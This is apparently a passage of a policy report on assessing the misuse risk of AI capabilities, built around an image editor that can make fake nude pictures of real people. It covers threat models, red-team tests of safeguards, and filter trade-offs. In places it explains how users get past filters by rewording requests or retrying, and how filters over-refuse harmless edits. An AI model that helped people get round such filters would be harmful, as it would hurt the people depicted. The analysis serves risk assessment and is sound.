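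The results depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. The choice of losses matters even more. They defined six losses from the developer's point of view, including the loss of proprietary information and of control over its own code, and left harm to society for a higher level of analysis. That suited their question, but if an image company did the same, the harm to the woman in the photograph might appear in its analysis only as a threat to the company's reputation, or not at all.

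### Threat models and capability thresholds

Conventional risk standards assume that an assessor knows roughly what a product is for. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) points out that a system that gives medical advice would have to meet different requirements if somebody used it to run job interviews. General-purpose models often have no intended purpose, or a very broad one, and their developers have mostly responded by measuring what the models can do.

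*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a method that starts with a threat model, an account of who might want to cause harm, why, how they would use the AI system and how much damage they could do. Researchers use the threat model to work out which capabilities matter, then set a capability threshold for each, which is the level at which access to the model would significantly increase somebody's ability to cause severe harm "relative to existing tools".

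Testers then give the model tasks that stand in for the harmful activity. If the model does badly, the developer can argue that it cannot cause the harm and needs no special safeguards. If it does well, the developer adds safeguards, and a red team plays the attacker and tries to defeat them. The red team may get unfair advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to compensate for the far greater effort that real attackers may put in.

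The argument from inability works only if the testers tried hard. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which researchers improved a model's performance on a set of hacking tests by up to 20 times by letting it use tools and reason step by step. A low score can therefore mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. Thresholds can also be vague. People may disagree about what counts as "meaningfully" helping an amateur build a bioweapon, and no one can ethically let an amateur finish building one as a test. And because developers can't test constantly, they need to leave a margin in case a model crosses a threshold between tests.

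Fake nudes would be easier to test. The threshold might be that someone with no retouching skill can make a convincing one within five minutes, and testers could carry out the whole task on photographs of consenting adult volunteers. But Shah and colleagues consider only harms severe enough to "significantly harm humanity", which excludes fake nudes.

Their definition of misuse also leaves out apps built to make fake nude images of people, because it covers only harm "against the intent of the developer". *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) covers the use of such apps by defining misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, though this still leaves out accidents.

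Ziosi and colleagues object more generally that a capability threshold is only a proxy for risk. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit concerns the likelihood of harm while the product is in use, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model could do and often leaves out circumstances such as who is trying to misuse it. Ziosi and colleagues also find that many companies examine how people can access and configure a model less systematically than they examine its capabilities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that a system is safe, says developers face an even more basic difficulty because it is still unclear which hazardous events they should look for in the most advanced systems.

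### What a restriction costs

An assessor who has found a hazard still has to decide where to intervene. Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain: someone gets the capability, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. With a fake nude, the developer can act at the first stage by removing nude pictures from the training data or filtering requests. A social network can limit the harm by recognising the picture and taking it down. Police and courts can respond by punishing whoever made it.

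Later measures tend to be more precise, because more of the facts are available. A moderator who finds the picture posted under the woman's name, with an insult beside it, has much more information than was available to a filter that processed only an instruction to change her clothes. But by then her colleagues may have seen the picture. Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on a capability are justified when later measures aren't enough, the harm is large, and the restriction can be well targeted. They give DeepNude, an early undressing app, as an example of a capability the world would be better without.

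Nearly every restriction also gets in the way of good uses, which is the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Anderljung and Hazell express it as the product of two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse caught ÷ average effect on a use caught)

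Multiplying them gives the ratio of the harm the restriction prevents to the benefit it destroys. If the ratio is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, ignoring the cost of running it. The "effect" terms account for partial obstruction. For example, a shop that gets its picture by rewording the request loses a minute but keeps the benefit of the edit.

Developers can make a restriction more targeted in several ways. A drug-discovery service could withhold highly toxic molecules by default but release them to approved researchers working on antidotes. An image service could look for a pattern across one customer's requests, which is more informative than any single request. An invisible watermark hardly affects a shop's product photographs, but it helps social networks recognise AI-generated pictures.

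In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell expected filters on image requests to produce many more false alarms than correct catches. That year, for example, DALL-E 2 refused a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Filters have improved a great deal since then. In OpenAI's tests of Sora 2, they caught nearly all the sexual videos of real people and blocked few harmless ones. But false alarms can still outnumber correct catches when misuse is rare enough.

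### A procedure in six steps

The following procedure is this report's synthesis, though several of its steps come from the methods above.

1. Describe what the system does without naming a purpose.
2. List the people it could harm, including those who never use it.
3. Apply the five tests to each harmful use.
4. Estimate the rate, volume and severity of the harm, with and without safeguards.
5. Write down what evidence would change the classification.
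6. Repeat the analysis after release.

For a photo editor, the first step might produce this description: "The user supplies a photograph and a written instruction. The system returns the same photograph with the requested part changed and everything else, including faces, left as it was." The description leaves out the product's purpose, so words such as "creative" or "for professionals" don't belong in it. This is a departure from ISO 12100, which also requires designers to identify the operations a machine performs, but only after they determine its intended use. The maker's statement of purpose is useful later, as evidence of how the maker designed and promoted the product.

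The second step, which comes from safety engineering, is to list the people a capability could affect. Designers who follow Standards Malaysia's text consider operators, people at neighbouring machines, office staff, and visitors who may know nothing about the machine, including children. For a photo editor, the list includes the person in the photograph, who may never have heard of the editor, and anyone who might receive the edited picture and believe it. It also includes customers whose own pictures could leak.

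The five tests in the third step are also part of this report's synthesis. The editor uses the same operation to undress somebody as to change their jacket. If an ordinary request is also enough, with no workaround, then undressing people is a core affordance of the editor. Separability affects which safeguards are worth trying, the share of use belongs in the fourth step's estimates, and design and promotion affect how much blame the maker deserves.

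It is standard practice to estimate likelihood and severity, and to compare the risk before safeguards (inherent risk) with the risk after them (residual risk). For severity, under the machinery standard, designers consider both the most likely harm and the worst foreseeable one, even if it is improbable. The worst harm from a fake nude may be much more serious than embarrassment, for instance if somebody uses it for blackmail.

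The fifth step, also part of the synthesis, is to set a rule for interpreting the results before testing the safeguards, to stop an assessor from explaining away bad ones. For example, the developer might commit to the rule that undressing people stops being a core affordance of the released editor if fewer than one in 20 unskilled testers succeed within five ordinary attempts. It would remain a core affordance of the underlying model, which matters if somebody steals or publishes that model. Without such a rule, a company that finds one in five testers succeeding could decide afterwards that one in five is rare.

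Repeating a hazard analysis is a well-established practice. ISO/IEC recommend reviewing the level of tolerable risk as technology improves, and Pouget and Zuhdi describe how manufacturers in regulated industries keep monitoring products after sale and update their risk files. An AI developer should also repeat the analysis whenever it adds a feature, opens the tool to a new group of users or relaxes a filter.

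### A million edits a day

Suppose people make a million edits a day with a photo editor, and the developer doesn't know before release whether 0.1% or 3% of them will be abusive. The editor's safeguards block 90% of abusive edits and 2% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented.

| Invented example: a million edits a day | 0.1% abusive | 3% abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive edits a day without safeguards | 1,000 | 30,000 |
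| Abusive edits a day with safeguards | 100 | 3,000 |
| Abusive edits a year with safeguards | 36,500 | 1,095,000 |
| Harmless edits blocked each day | 19,980 | 19,400 |
| Harmless edits blocked for each abusive edit stopped | 22 | 0.7 |

In the best case, with the lower rate and the safeguards working, about one edit in 10,000 is abusive, but the editor still produces 36,500 abusive pictures a year. If one in 50 of them reaches people who know the victim, that is two a day. The editor would then be harming more people than many products that governments have recalled, even though the company could accurately call the abuse a tiny fraction of its traffic.

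The abuse rate matters as much as the safeguards. At a 3% abuse rate, the safeguarded editor makes three times as many abusive pictures as the unprotected editor does at 0.1%. Growth matters too, because if the safeguarded editor became ten times as popular at the 0.1% rate, it would be back to 1,000 abusive pictures a day with the same filters.

The last row of the table shows how much the safeguards interfere with good uses. If a block completely prevents an edit, whether abusive or harmless, the Misuse-Use Tradeoff at the lower abuse rate exceeds 1 only when an abusive picture does more than 22 times as much harm as a harmless edit does good. That is a low bar, because a customer who can't recolour a jacket can use other software, while a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her can't make them forget it. At the higher rate, under the same assumption, the safeguards would be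 worthwhile even if the harm and the good were equal.

It also matters whether the filter stops 90% of attempts or 90% of people, because people can try again. Suppose 1,000 people each want one abusive picture, every attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, and each person tries up to five times. About 41% of them would succeed (1 − 0.9⁵), producing roughly 410 pictures, compared with 100 if each person tried only once. Undressing people would still be a core affordance under the one-in-20 rule, because pressing the button again isn't much of a workaround. If the filter stopped 99% of attempts, about 4.9% of people would succeed and the editor would narrowly pass.

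What the developer should do before release depends on which column is right, but the classification doesn't, because the editor works the same way in both. Measured rates vary with the population and the setting. On Grok's public account, confirmed abuse was about 3% of image conversations even after X had restricted the tool, so a developer of a similar editor would be unwise to plan for 0.1%.

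An assessor can't calculate from these figures how many abusive pictures are tolerable, because ISO/IEC define tolerable risk by "the current values of society". Pouget and Zuhdi report that European standards bodies are reluctant to set limits for harm to fundamental rights because they feel they lack the expertise and the authority. Consumer and digital-rights groups agree that such decisions belong in the democratic process. A developer can supply the estimates but shouldn't decide alone what is acceptable.

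### Safety outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of an AI model. In phishing, one of their examples, a criminal emails people to trick them into revealing passwords. The email may be indistinguishable from an ordinary one, because the danger lies in the website it links to, which the model writing the email has no access to. If they are right, an assessor can't determine whether a model is safe by studying it.

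Whether a system is safe from misuse depends largely on the wider setting in which people use it. Shah and colleagues, who work for a developer, also hold that establishing such safety requires looking at that setting. The share of harmful use can differ greatly between settings, as it did for versions of the same image models on two different websites. An assessor should therefore apply the procedure to a particular release, with its users, price and filters, and should not expect the result to hold for another.

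The model's capabilities still matter. An image editor that can't produce a realistic body can't make a convincing fake nude in any setting. If anyone can download a model, changing it before release may be the developer's only strong safeguard. Phishing is also an unusually favourable example for the objection. With a fake nude, much of the harm is in the image itself, which a filter can examine. The main thing the filter can't determine is whether the person shown consented.

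### Only the additional harm

Another objection is that a developer should answer only for marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what existing tools cause. People could make fake nudes with photo-editing software long before AI. Suppose 1,000 people a day each use the new editor to make one fake nude, and 800 of them would otherwise have used an undressing site. Withholding the editor would then prevent only 200 of those 1,000 pictures.

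The figure of 200 is the right one for predicting the effect of withholding a tool. It doesn't settle whether undressing is a core affordance, which depends on how the editor works and not on what its rivals sell. It is also a poor guide to whether the editor needs a filter, because the company makes all 1,000 pictures and can refuse to make them without waiting for anybody else to act.

The result also depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. A baseline that moves with each release can hide a steady increase in risk, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic. If each of 20 successive models adds 5% to the risk from the one before, every developer can call its own contribution small, but the risk ends up about 2.7 times as high (1.05²⁰).

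The machinery standard has a better rule for comparisons. A designer may compare a machine's risks with those of a similar one only if that machine meets the safety standard for its type and the two have comparable uses, hazards and conditions. The designer still has to assess the new machine itself. For example, if one band saw cuts meat and a similar one cuts wood, the designer has to assess the risks from each material. Under this rule, the developer of an image editor couldn't use an undressing site as its baseline, because the site isn't acceptable. Older photo-editing software would be a fairer baseline. Making a convincing fake with it took time and skill, so the new editor's marginal risk would be large.

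### Whether every useful tool fails

A capability can be acceptable even if this procedure finds that misuse is one of its core affordances. Knives can cut people, cars can hit them, and almost any powerful tool can harm someone who hasn't agreed to its use. An assessor who treated every such capability as unacceptable would have to ban most ordinary tools.

ISO/IEC observe that people often misunderstand "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. For a kitchen knife, the third step shows that wounding is a core affordance, and the fourth gives the reasons for leaving knives on sale. For the photo editor, the same two steps lead to filters and an upload rule, not a ban on editing photographs.

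The objection is stronger as a prediction about how people will behave. A journalist or a rival's lawyer who finds "core affordance" in a company's files may quote it as a confession, however carefully the assessor separated it from the estimate of risk. That gives companies a reason to avoid the label, or even the analysis. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring every developer to use the same terms, so that the label alone would not single any of them out.

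No team can take every capability of a general-purpose model through all six steps, because such a model has thousands of capabilities, whereas a kitchen knife has only a handful. Published lists of AI risks can help a team choose where to start, though Ziosi and colleagues pass on a warning that such lists can give a misleading sense of completeness. A team can sensibly begin with the capabilities that the company advertises most heavily, since those are the ones it has made easiest to use and that most people will try.
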